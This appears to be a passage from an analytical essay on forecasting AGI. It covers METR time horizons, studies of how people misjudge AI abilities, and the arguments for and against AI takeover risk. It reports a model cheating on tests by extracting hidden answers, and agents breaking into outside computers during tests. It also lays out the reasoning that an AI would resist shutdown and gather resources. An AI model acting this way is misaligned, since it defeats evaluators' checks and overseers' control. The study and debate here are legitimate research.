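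Estimates of the rate depend on which models they include. The 2025 paper found a doubling about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 of its 33 models with a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024. A correction in March lowered some recent values, and the usual figure is now about four months.

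The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, covers many more subjects. Epoch assumes that each model has a single level of capability, *C*, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *a*, which says how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The expected score is then

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

Epoch estimates all these quantities together from the available scores. It can therefore compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores connect the tests, and the index can keep rising after a benchmark is saturated. Epoch set the arbitrary scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On that scale, GPT-4 is at about 126, and GPT-6 Astra was at 167 in September 2026. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

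The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, which agrees closely with METR's rate but doesn't independently confirm it, because the rule comes from models that METR had already measured. The index also assumes that the general factor exists. It gives each model one level of capability, so it can't show that a model has become much better at mathematics and no better at design.

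Lewis (2026) makes a more basic objection in *General capability*. He argues that no measure of AI capability has steps that each represent the same amount of improvement, as each degree on a thermometer represents the same amount of warming. Without such a scale, we can't say that AI is improving exponentially. For example, nobody knows whether doubling the length of tasks AI can do from one minute to two is as large a gain in ability as doubling it from one week to two. The measures are still useful for ranking models, but the shape of the curve, and so any date read off it, depends on the choice of scale.

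### From sixteen hours to a working month

A working month is about 167 hours. To get from 16 hours to 167, the horizon has to double log₂(167 ÷ 16) times, or about 3.4 times. How long that takes depends on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Time to reach a working month |
|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months |
| 4 months | 13.5 months |
| 7 months | 24 months |

METR published the figure for Mythos Preview in May 2026, so the four-month rate gives a date of mid-2027 and the seven-month rate gives spring 2028. These dates are not forecasts of AGI, since a system that could do a month of programming might still be unable to run a meeting or wire a house. But month-long projects would go far beyond the self-contained feats that Bundy had in mind. By METR's definition, a long task has parts that depend on one another, such as debugging a complex system where each repair uncovers a new fault. A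 thousand one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could each do one.

The calculation assumes that the exponential trend will continue. METR found that an exponential curve fits the data for models from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line. It has not tried to estimate where growth might level off, because it has seen no slowdown and because early data are consistent with very different ceilings. We therefore can't use the fit to predict when the trend will end.

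The starting point is uncertain too, because METR has few tasks long enough to challenge the best models. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's set take a person 16 hours or more. METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. Its estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, and METR researcher David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." If the horizon doubles every four months, it would take 20 months to grow from 5 hours to a working month, but just over 5 months to grow from 66 hours.

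Success half the time is also a low standard for most work. On METR's tasks, according to Naam, Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about four hours. If its 50% horizon was 16 hours, then *b* in METR's formula is 1, and the same curve gives these horizons:

| Success rate required | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4 hours |
| 90% | 1 hour 47 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes |

The last row is only an illustration, since METR says it would need many more tasks to measure a 99% horizon. How much reliability matters depends on the job. A model that succeeds half the time is very useful if someone can check its work quickly, because a failed attempt wastes little time, but it is much less useful if checking takes as long as doing the work. Starting from 4 hours, the 80% horizon would reach a working month in about 21 months if it doubled every four months, and in more than three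 years if it doubled every seven.

Models also cheat. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about hidden tests. Sol's horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored such attempts. If horizons double every four months, that difference equals about a year and a half of progress. The higher figure would mean that AI's horizon had passed one working month by June 2026, but METR considered none of the values reliable and did not think Sol was far ahead of other leading models.

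### Other kinds of work

METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results checked by computer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other fields, including self-driving and using a computer through its screen, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. Across all economically valuable work, METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude. A field whose horizon is a hundredth of software's would take more than two years to reach software's current level, assuming its horizon also doubles every four months.

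Naam thinks the horizon is misleading even for AI research, which is mostly software work. Using figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own researchers' agents perform, he estimates that the agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous requests, impossible tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolating from benchmark scores would give tasks 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

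Some of that gap comes from how METR measured human completion times. Its professionals were new to each task, and Naam notes that someone who knows the project might be up to ten times faster. A job that METR counts as ten hours could therefore take a researcher at OpenAI one hour. Even with that correction, the benchmark-based estimate would be more than three times too high.

Naam also says that the 80% horizon at OpenAI has grown far more slowly than the trend predicts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a more mixed picture:

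| Human time needed | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could handle at those success rates had more than doubled in seven months. If we fit METR's curve to these four numbers, using the middle of each range, the 50% horizon rises from a little under an hour to a little over two hours, a doubling time of about five months. The 80% horizon hardly changes, rising from about 13 minutes to 16. The 80% figures are shaky because they depend on tasks much shorter than any in the table. The tasks may also have changed as researchers came to trust their agents with more.

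On this reading, METR is roughly right about the pace of progress and Naam is right about reliability. Agents are improving quickly on long tasks that they sometimes complete, but slowly on short tasks that they should almost always complete. An employer who wanted to leave an agent alone with a month's work would have to wait much longer than the 50% trend suggests.

OpenAI's agents are also much better at some types of work than others. They succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. These are all technical jobs in one company, so a strong general factor across models is evidently compatible with very uneven abilities within a single model. Comparable figures from Anthropic are not available, and the company removed most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration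 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had found most informative.

METR has also tried measuring in money instead of time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget up to which an AI gets more improvement for the money than people do. The test was a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where people spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. METR let six models spend up to $10,000 each. Two older ones, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, made no real progress. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%, and the highest expenditure horizon was $3,300. The agents were good value for small improvements, but people did better with larger budgets. This was one contest, and the agents started from a record that people had already refined many times, so few easy gains were left.

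By September METR was using a wider mix of tasks. It tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five of them, including a low-budget version of the same contest and a set of conceptual arguments (METR, 2026). In November it updated its time-horizon chart. In the title of their new study, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure".

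METR's update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at work that required judgment. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

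This fits the ARC Prize Foundation's view that models can automate only fields in which a computer can check the answers, since it may take months to find out whether a research idea was good. The trend in software therefore supports an early arrival of AGI only if progress on checkable tasks also improves judgment. We can't learn whether it does from the studies of the general factor, because nearly all their tests had answer keys.

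## Experiments on how people judge an AI's abilities

Bundy's account of the danger depends on the claim that people who see a machine excel at one task expect it to excel at others. Researchers have tested this by showing people some of a system's results and asking how it will do on other questions, often with a bonus for good guesses.

### Whether people expect one general ability

In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) came close to testing Bundy's claim directly. They recruited 203 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Each answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities or mathematics. After each set, participants guessed their own score and that of a partner, who was either another person or an "AI system". The AI partners were language models chosen to be about as accurate on each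 topic as the human partners. Two-thirds of the participants learned the true scores after each set.

Participants who never saw the true scores expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 points out of 12 on average, and another person to beat them by 0.8. Feedback corrected much of this within four to six sets. But after 16 sets, participants still rated the more accurate AI partners about 0.6 points above equally accurate people.

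Participants also expected the AI's abilities to rise and fall together. When they saw a weak AI partner's scores, they lowered their estimates for all four topics, even though their estimates for mathematics and video games were already too low. Kelly and colleagues call this a "general intelligence" bias. Participants noticed some of the AI's strengths and weaknesses, but not enough of them.

This expectation is a reasonable one to start with, because language models' scores on different tests are correlated. But the participants were wrong to keep it after the feedback showed otherwise. The study covers only trivia, and its participants were not experts in AI or in the subjects of the questions.

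### How a better model can do worse

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, covered a wider range of subjects. They studied the "human generalization function", their term for how someone who has seen a model answer one question estimates its chance of answering another correctly. Participants first estimated the chance that an unnamed LLM would get a question right. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks that ranged from law and literature to logic puzzles.

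For most pairs of questions picked at random, people did not change their estimate. The researchers had to train a program to find pairs that would change people's minds, and most of the data comes from pairs it selected. In their examples, a correct answer about human rights can affect what people expect on a related question, but a correct answer about a television comedy doesn't affect what they expect in arithmetic. People generalize mainly between subjects they see as related, which counts against the strongest version of Bundy's claim, that one spectacular success makes a machine seem clever at everything.

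Even limited generalization about a model's abilities can lead people to give it the wrong tasks. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not the simpler single-variable calculus. A user who sees the first model fail at calculus gives it only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. The same user sees the second model succeed at multivariable calculus, concludes that it can do all mathematics, and gives it equal amounts of all three subjects. The second model then gets a third of its work wrong, even though it can do everything the first can and more.

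To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's expectations matched eight LLMs' actual answers. The score for each question is

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where *y* is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *b* is the chance of success that a person would give it. The number α sets how much wrong answers count. A cautious user, who relies on the model only when at least 99% sure of it, corresponds to α = 99. The researchers then rescaled the totals to lie between 0 and 1, and higher is better:

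| | User who needs to be 50% sure | User who needs to be 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 ranked first for the relaxed user and last for the cautious one, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, did the opposite. But the scores in the last column are very close and come from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so the order there may be due to chance. The beliefs in this test were also predictions from a program trained on the survey, not fresh answers from people.

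Another result in the same column is more secure. When α is 99, nearly all of the score comes from questions the model got wrong. All eight models, good and bad, scored about 0.38, which means people would give each model roughly a 60% chance of correctly answering questions it was going to fail.

### Projecting human difficulty onto AI

In *Human Learning about AI*, the Harvard economists Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) argue that people make these mistakes because they assume that whatever is hard for humans is hard for AI. Mitchell thought this assumption helped make the first-step fallacy tempting, and it affects how much people learn from an AI's success or failure.

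An invented example shows why. Suppose a teacher doesn't know whether a new student is strong or weak at mathematics:

| | Strong student's chance | Weak student's chance | Odds of "strong" after a success | Odds of "strong" after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy sum | 99% | 90% | 1.1 times as high | A tenth as high |
| Hard problem | 60% | 20% | 3 times as high | Half as high |

A teacher should be impressed when a student solves a hard problem and alarmed when a student fails an easy sum. Judging this way is sensible with students, but it misleads people about a machine for which different tasks are hard.

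Dreyfuss and Raux studied how people judge an AI's abilities, using 414 multiple-choice problems from an international mathematics test for schools. They measured each problem's difficulty for people by how many got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% correctly, against 67% for the average person, and its chance of success had no relation to how hard people found the problem. They then asked 911 participants to predict ChatGPT's answers and 222 to predict those of a random person.

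Participants expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that people find hard. This effect was about half as strong as when they predicted a human's performance, so they made some allowance for the difference between ChatGPT and people. They also raised their estimates more after ChatGPT solved a hard problem than after it solved an easy one, and lowered them more after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one. Neither adjustment was justified, because how hard people find a problem did not predict how well ChatGPT would do on it.

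A further experiment tested how people act on such beliefs. Participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a person or to an AI, and saw after each one whether their choice had succeeded. The problems came in two labelled sets. On the easy set people succeeded 78% of the time and the AI 66%, and on the hard set people succeeded 23% of the time and the AI 66%. The best policy was therefore to give the easy set to people and the hard set to the AI. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up giving it both sets. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", only 15% did, and the share who split the work correctly rose from 55% to 73%.

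The researchers chose success rates that would make this mistake likely, so the 34% doesn't estimate how often people over-rely on AI in ordinary life. The study had only 117 participants, and the two versions differed in several ways, so we can't tell which change helped. Still, the results suggest that making systems look less like people would be an easy addition to Bundy's proposal that they warn users about their limits.

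Trusting the AI too far was a small mistake in this setting, much smaller than refusing to use it. With ten problems of each kind, splitting the work between people and the AI would give 14.4 correct answers on average, compared with 13.2 if the AI did everything and 10.1 if people did.

### The same error in reverse

Projecting human difficulty onto AI can also make people underrate it. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and raising children. Most of Dewey's answers are useful, but it sometimes misunderstands a question. The researchers showed some of these failures to about 900 parents and expectant parents. Half saw mistakes a person might make, and half saw mistakes that seemed bizarre, although other parents had rated both kinds equally useless. In the researchers' example, a parent asks which car seat to buy. Advice about where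 to install the seat would be an understandable mistake, and advice about baby food a bizarre one.

The bizarre mistakes reduced trust in Dewey by 75% more than the understandable ones did. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who had seen the bizarre mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Only about 6 people (1.3%) in the first group and 15 (3.3%) in the second went on to use Dewey, so the effect on use is much less certain than the effect on trust.

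People may learn more readily from an AI's failures than from its successes. For a sample of question pairs, the program that Vafa and colleagues trained on their survey predicted a 46% chance that people would change their estimate after a wrong answer, and a 32% chance after a right one. Bundy's examples were all famous successes, so his account doesn't cover how people respond to failures.

Sceptics about AGI can make this error. ChatGPT became notorious for miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry" when it could already pass an MBA exam. A person who couldn't count letters would be unlikely to pass the exam, but ChatGPT's miscounting was weak evidence of how it would do on the exam. Failures on easy tasks are still good evidence about similar easy tasks. This matters because common sense, which Bundy named as the main obstacle to general intelligence, consists largely of tasks that people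 find easy.

None of these experiments asked people whether AGI is near. They show that people make mistakes when they predict how an AI will do on one trivia or mathematics question from how it did on another. Inferring general intelligence from success at Go is a much larger step. It is plausible that the same habit is behind both inferences, but these experiments don't show that.

### Whether experience or expertise helps

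The models in these experiments are years old, and people might make fewer of these errors now that they have more experience with AI. More recent work gives some reason to doubt this, though it concerns slightly different beliefs.

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) reports an experiment from January 2025 with 300 Americans. Participants made nine choices about money, such as how much to give to a stranger or stake on a bet. They then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus if their predictions were close to the average choice of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

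| | People's own choice | Their prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens staked on a 35% chance to triple them, out of 100 | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Number chosen in a guessing game, from 0 to 100 | 51 | 49 | 24 |

In all nine problems, the average prediction was much closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's. Participants also expected the AI to share their tastes. For every extra token someone gave to the stranger, their prediction for the AI rose by about a third of a token. In September 2025 the researchers asked 300 new participants to predict other people's choices instead. These participants projected their own tastes onto people only slightly more than the first group had onto the AI.

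He and colleagues found no evidence that more frequent AI users made better predictions or projected their own tastes less. These choices have no right answers, so the experiment measured what people think an AI would prefer, not what they think it can do. Someone could misjudge GPT-4o's generosity but still judge its mathematical ability correctly. The researchers also expect that newer models may behave more as the average person predicts. But people's tendency to project their own tastes should be harder to eliminate, because people with different tastes will make different predictions about the same model, and they can't all be right.

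*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports three preregistered studies that are closer to everyday use. They used 12 types of task, each with an easy and a difficult version, and the main finding was that people overestimate the benefits of AI on simple tasks. Even someone who knew exactly what the AI could do could make this mistake, because asking for help and checking the answer take time, and a simple task leaves little time to save.

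Professionals who are experts in their own work, but not in AI, can also misjudge an AI's abilities. Dreyfuss and Raux cite an experiment in which management consultants became less productive with GPT-4 when they misjudged whether a task was within its abilities. In another experiment they cite, radiologists given high-quality AI predictions were no more accurate than without them, because they gave the predictions the wrong weight.

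*Position: Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI researchers, too, read too much into AI results. Its main example is a 2023 study that found the latitude and longitude of places encoded in the internal activity of Meta's language model Llama-2. Many people online took this as a sign that the model understood the world. In reply, Altmeyer and colleagues gave an untrained network data that included blurred coordinates, and recovered a rough map from its activity too.

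This comparison is less damaging than it looks, because the untrained network received the coordinates as input, while Llama-2 received only place names and must have learned the locations in training. A better demonstration used a language model trained on statements from the US Federal Reserve. Researchers could estimate inflation from the model's internal activity, which might suggest that it had some grasp of economics. But when they gave it sentences about rising and falling numbers of birds, the inflation estimates rose and fell too, though somewhat less than they did for sentences about prices. The model's internal activity evidently reflected the wording more than the economics.

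Altmeyer and colleagues also review psychological research on why people see minds in machines. People use their own experience as a template for anything they find hard to understand, and they look for evidence that supports what they already believe. Researchers also have a motive to read a surprising result as progress towards AGI, because they have careers and money at stake. These tendencies and incentives make it likely that experts share the bias, but Altmeyer and colleagues didn't test any experts. A direct test would give AI researchers the same tasks as Kelly's or Dreyfuss's participants and compare the results.

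### Whether fear of superintelligence distracts from present harms

Bundy's second psychological claim is that worrying about superintelligence distracts people from the harm that dumb machines already do. If he is right, that would be a reason to give warnings about superintelligence less publicity, but the warnings could still be true.

The claim became popular in 2023, when several well-known AI researchers and executives warned of human extinction. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial from that year, which told readers to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today, and said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the British House of Lords also said that exaggerated fears about human existence must not distract policymakers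 from more immediate problems, such as cyberattacks and disinformation.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. In the first experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second, they rated how likely such outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be. In the third, they rated all three.

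The news about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by a smaller amount in the third that could easily be chance. They should have fallen if attention to one danger reduced attention to the other. In every group in the third experiment, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

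One result points the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats rated the *impact* of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the large number of hypotheses, this just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.051). The larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11 points. Its reported *p*-value implies that the true effect probably lies between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, so a fall as large as the second experiment's is unlikely. However, half the participants in the second experiment were British and everyone in the third was American, so a difference between the countries could also explain the discrepancy.

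The results rule out a large distraction effect among Americans but not a small one, so the paper's title is firmer than its evidence. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, give another reason to think that the public is hard to distract in this way. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They also argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public engagement. The researchers come from advocacy groups that want to mobilize people, so they have a practical interest in finding out what works. However, they did not measure whether one message weakens another.

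Surveys like these can't show how legislators and funders divide their attention. A participant can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a committee that spends a day on superintelligence has one less day for facial recognition. The experiments also measured the effect of reading a few news items once, while a legislator may hear the same warnings from lobbyists and constituents for years.

The actions of governments and foundations in 2023 are mixed evidence on whether warnings about extinction distract from AI's other harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October after months of publicity about extinction, also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. In August, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. It was the foundation's largest grant to the group up to then. But at Britain's AI Safety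 Summit in November, most of the sessions on risk were about catastrophic dangers. The organizers said that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. That may have been a sensible division of labour or the distraction that critics feared. To tell which, we would need to know what the same governments would have done about bias if nobody had warned them about extinction.

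## Danger to humans and danger to humanity

In his reply to Abramson, Bundy wrote that overrating narrow systems leads to "real danger to humans, but not to humanity". He defined neither danger, but he illustrated the first with a diagnosis program that recommends the wrong treatment and a self-driving car that crashes in a situation its makers did not foresee. A danger to humans, then, is harm to any number of people that leaves humanity able to survive and control its own future. A danger to humanity is a threat of extinction, permanent collapse of civilization, or permanent loss of human control.

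The number of deaths isn't enough to distinguish a danger to humanity from a danger to humans. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, but the population recovered within a couple of hundred years. A permanent loss of control to machines might kill nobody at first. Bundy mentions the fear that machines will keep people as pets, which would be a danger to humanity even if those people lived well.

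Philosophers use the term "existential risk" for roughly what this section calls danger to humanity. Nick Bostrom defined it in 2002 as the risk of an outcome that would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defines it as a risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, defines it more simply as anything that could cause human extinction or the irreversible decline of civilization.

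These definitions differ in some unusual cases. Suppose a government used AI to hold living standards and liberties permanently at today's level. Nothing would decline, so Torres's definition would not cover this case, but Bostrom's and Ord's would if humanity could otherwise have done far better. Suppose instead that machines killed everyone and then built a flourishing civilization. Intelligent life from Earth would continue, so this might not count under Bostrom's wording, though it would plainly be the end of humanity in Bundy's sense.

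All the definitions depend on whether the damage is permanent. Nobody can observe that at the time, so calling a disaster recoverable is a forecast that could be wrong.

### How the distinction changes priorities

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, though he expected most people to rank these differences the other way.

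With a world population of 8.2 billion, the 99% war would kill about 8.1 billion people and leave 82 million, roughly the population of Germany. Killing the survivors too would raise the death toll by only 1%. Parfit's judgment depends on counting people who don't exist yet. The Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, and the survivors' descendants could rebuild. Someone who counts only people alive now doesn't have this reason to agree with him. The comparison also assumes that the survivors would recover, since otherwise both wars would end civilization for good.

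A risk of extinction can outweigh a harm that is sure to happen, even if we ignore future generations. Suppose AI has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing all 8.2 billion people alive. The expected number of deaths is 8.2 million, 82 times as many as from a faulty medical system that is certain to kill 100,000.

That isn't enough to decide where a government should spend its money. If a research programme would cut the chance of extinction by a hundredth, from 0.1% to 0.099%, it would save 82,000 lives in expectation. If the same money would repair the medical system, it would save 100,000 lives for certain, and Bundy's priority would be the better use of the money.

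The 1 in 1,000 is an invented number, and the answer depends on it entirely:

| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.2 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 82,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 820 |

Dubhashi and Lappin would reject this calculation because they think AI is too immature a technology for credible risk assessment. If nobody can tell which row applies, the calculation could justify an enormous programme or none.

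But that ignorance also makes it hard to defend the bottom row. Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, points out that even when experts agree that a catastrophic risk is minimal, they may be mistaken. Suppose we have a good argument that the chance of extinction is one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is wrong and the true chance is 1 in 100. The overall chance is then about 1 in 10,000, nearly all of it from the possibility of error. These numbers are also invented, so they can't support the 8.2 million figure, but they show how sure we would have to be of an argument before relying on a tiny probability derived from it.

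Dubhashi and Lappin are less dismissive than their objection suggests. They welcome work such as the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which grounds the worry in real machine-learning research and looks for practical ways to make systems safe.

### The direct argument from AGI to catastrophe

The argument that AGI would threaten humanity depends mostly on two ideas. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

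Bostrom supplied the other idea, most fully in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that almost any final goal gives a machine reasons to pursue the same intermediate goals. A machine whose goal is to make paper clips will make none if somebody switches it off, and it will make more if it has more metal, money and computing power. It therefore has reasons to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources, even if it has no hatred of people and no survival instinct. The same is true of a machine whose goal is to cure cancer or prove theorems.

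With the premises that Good and Bostrom take for granted, the argument has five:

1. Engineers will build AGI.
2. AGI will improve itself, or design successors, until machines are far more capable than people.
3. A machine can be that capable and still have goals that conflict with ours.
4. Those goals will give it strong reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown.
5. People will be unable to stop it.

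**Building AGI.** Floridi (2016), in *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*, denies that current technology leads to AGI. Like Stuart Dreyfus, he compares it to climbing a tree to reach the moon. Some of his evidence is out of date. In a contest he describes, a judge told a program that a car could not fit in a parking space because it was too small, and asked what was too small. The program replied that it was not a walking encyclopaedia. LLMs now answer such questions easily.

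Floridi's better point is that machines often succeed because people rearrange the world for them. Car manufacturers, for example, build factories around their robots. It is still fair to ask whether an AI that excels where a computer can check every answer succeeds for the same reason. However, the article doesn't fully support its title, since Floridi ends by warning that people may misuse smart technology "to the detriment of both the species and the planet".

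In his 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker objects that intelligence is not a substance a machine can keep adding to itself. He argues that a real system has to learn about the world one domain at a time, at the speed at which events unfold. Torres calculates that a simulated brain could do the work of an eight-year PhD in under five minutes, which implies thinking nearly a million times faster than a person. That might be true of a PhD in pure mathematics, but a doctoral student who has to wait three years for patients to respond to a drug would save very little time by thinking faster.

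**Conflicting goals.** Pinker also says that people who fear a takeover confuse intelligence with motivation. He argues that humans want to dominate rivals because natural selection made them competitive, and that intelligence alone wouldn't give a machine that desire. Torres replies that serious researchers don't expect an evil machine. A machine could harm people without hating them, just as builders destroy ant colonies because they want houses and have bulldozers. Pinker's distinction supports the premise of conflicting goals, because it implies that a very intelligent machine need not want what we want.

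Torres goes further and says that getting a machine's values 90% right may be no better than getting nine of the ten digits of a phone number right. But unlike phone numbers, many things still work when they are slightly wrong, and Torres gives little reason to think that values are more like phone numbers.

**Resources and shutdown.** Bostrom's reasoning fits a machine that pursues one open-ended goal as far as it can. It applies much less well to a machine whose only goal is to write a report by Friday, because conquering the world would do little to help it finish. It would still have some reason to avoid being shut down on Thursday, but that reason could be weak, and the risk of getting caught might outweigh it.

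Pinker calls the paper-clip story and others like it "self-refuting". He argues that they require people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but stupid enough to give it control of the world untested, and an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains but stupid enough to misunderstand a simple request. The second half of this argument fails because the machine could understand what we meant without being motivated to do it, as Pinker's own distinction between intelligence and motivation allows.

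The first half is stronger, and he backs it with the record of safety engineering. Deaths in industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% from their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century because engineers studied each year's accidents and changed their designs. They could do so because society as a whole could recover from each accident. An extinction would leave no engineers to learn from it, so the record is reassuring about dangers to humans but much less so about dangers to humanity.

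Pinker adds that an AI without human help would be "an impotent brain in a vat", and that no program had yet tried to take over a laboratory. This was fair in 2019, but by 2026 people had given AI agents internet access and other tools, and some of these agents had broken into outside organizations' computers during tests.

Because the argument needs all five premises, modest disagreements about each lead to a large disagreement about the conclusion. Someone who gives every premise a 90% chance, assuming the ones before it, should give the conclusion a 59% chance. At 50% each it is 3%, and at 20% each it is 0.03%. This may partly explain why experts' estimates of p(doom) are so far apart. The calculation covers only this one route to catastrophe, so a low figure would not show that AI is safe.

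### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Good's premise has the most new evidence. In 2017 Dubhashi and Lappin could say that no learning algorithm improved itself in a continuing loop. Laboratories now use their models to build new ones, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control.

Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in September, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026). People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading. The programmer Simon Willison drew attention to a chart of what the median OpenAI researcher spends on AI each day. By his account, the amount rose from near zero in February to about $600 in late August (Willison, 2026). This spending indicates how much researchers use AI but doesn't measure how much faster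 they make discoveries.

Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. This is consistent with the 26% figure. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to do half the work instantly.

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a case at Anthropic, where human review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more code.

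Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out what it would take for AI progress to keep accelerating without more researchers or more chips. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. Their basic condition is

a + b × c > 1.

Here *a* is the percentage by which the rate of new improvements rises when existing algorithms become 1% more efficient, not counting AI's help. It is usually below 1, because good ideas get harder to find. *b* is the percentage by which that rate rises when AI becomes 1% more capable, and *c* is the percentage by which AI becomes more capable when algorithms become 1% more efficient. If the total is 0.8, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by 13%, so growth slows toward zero. If it is 1.2, each doubling raises the growth rate by 15%. Good assumed, in effect, that the total must exceed 1.

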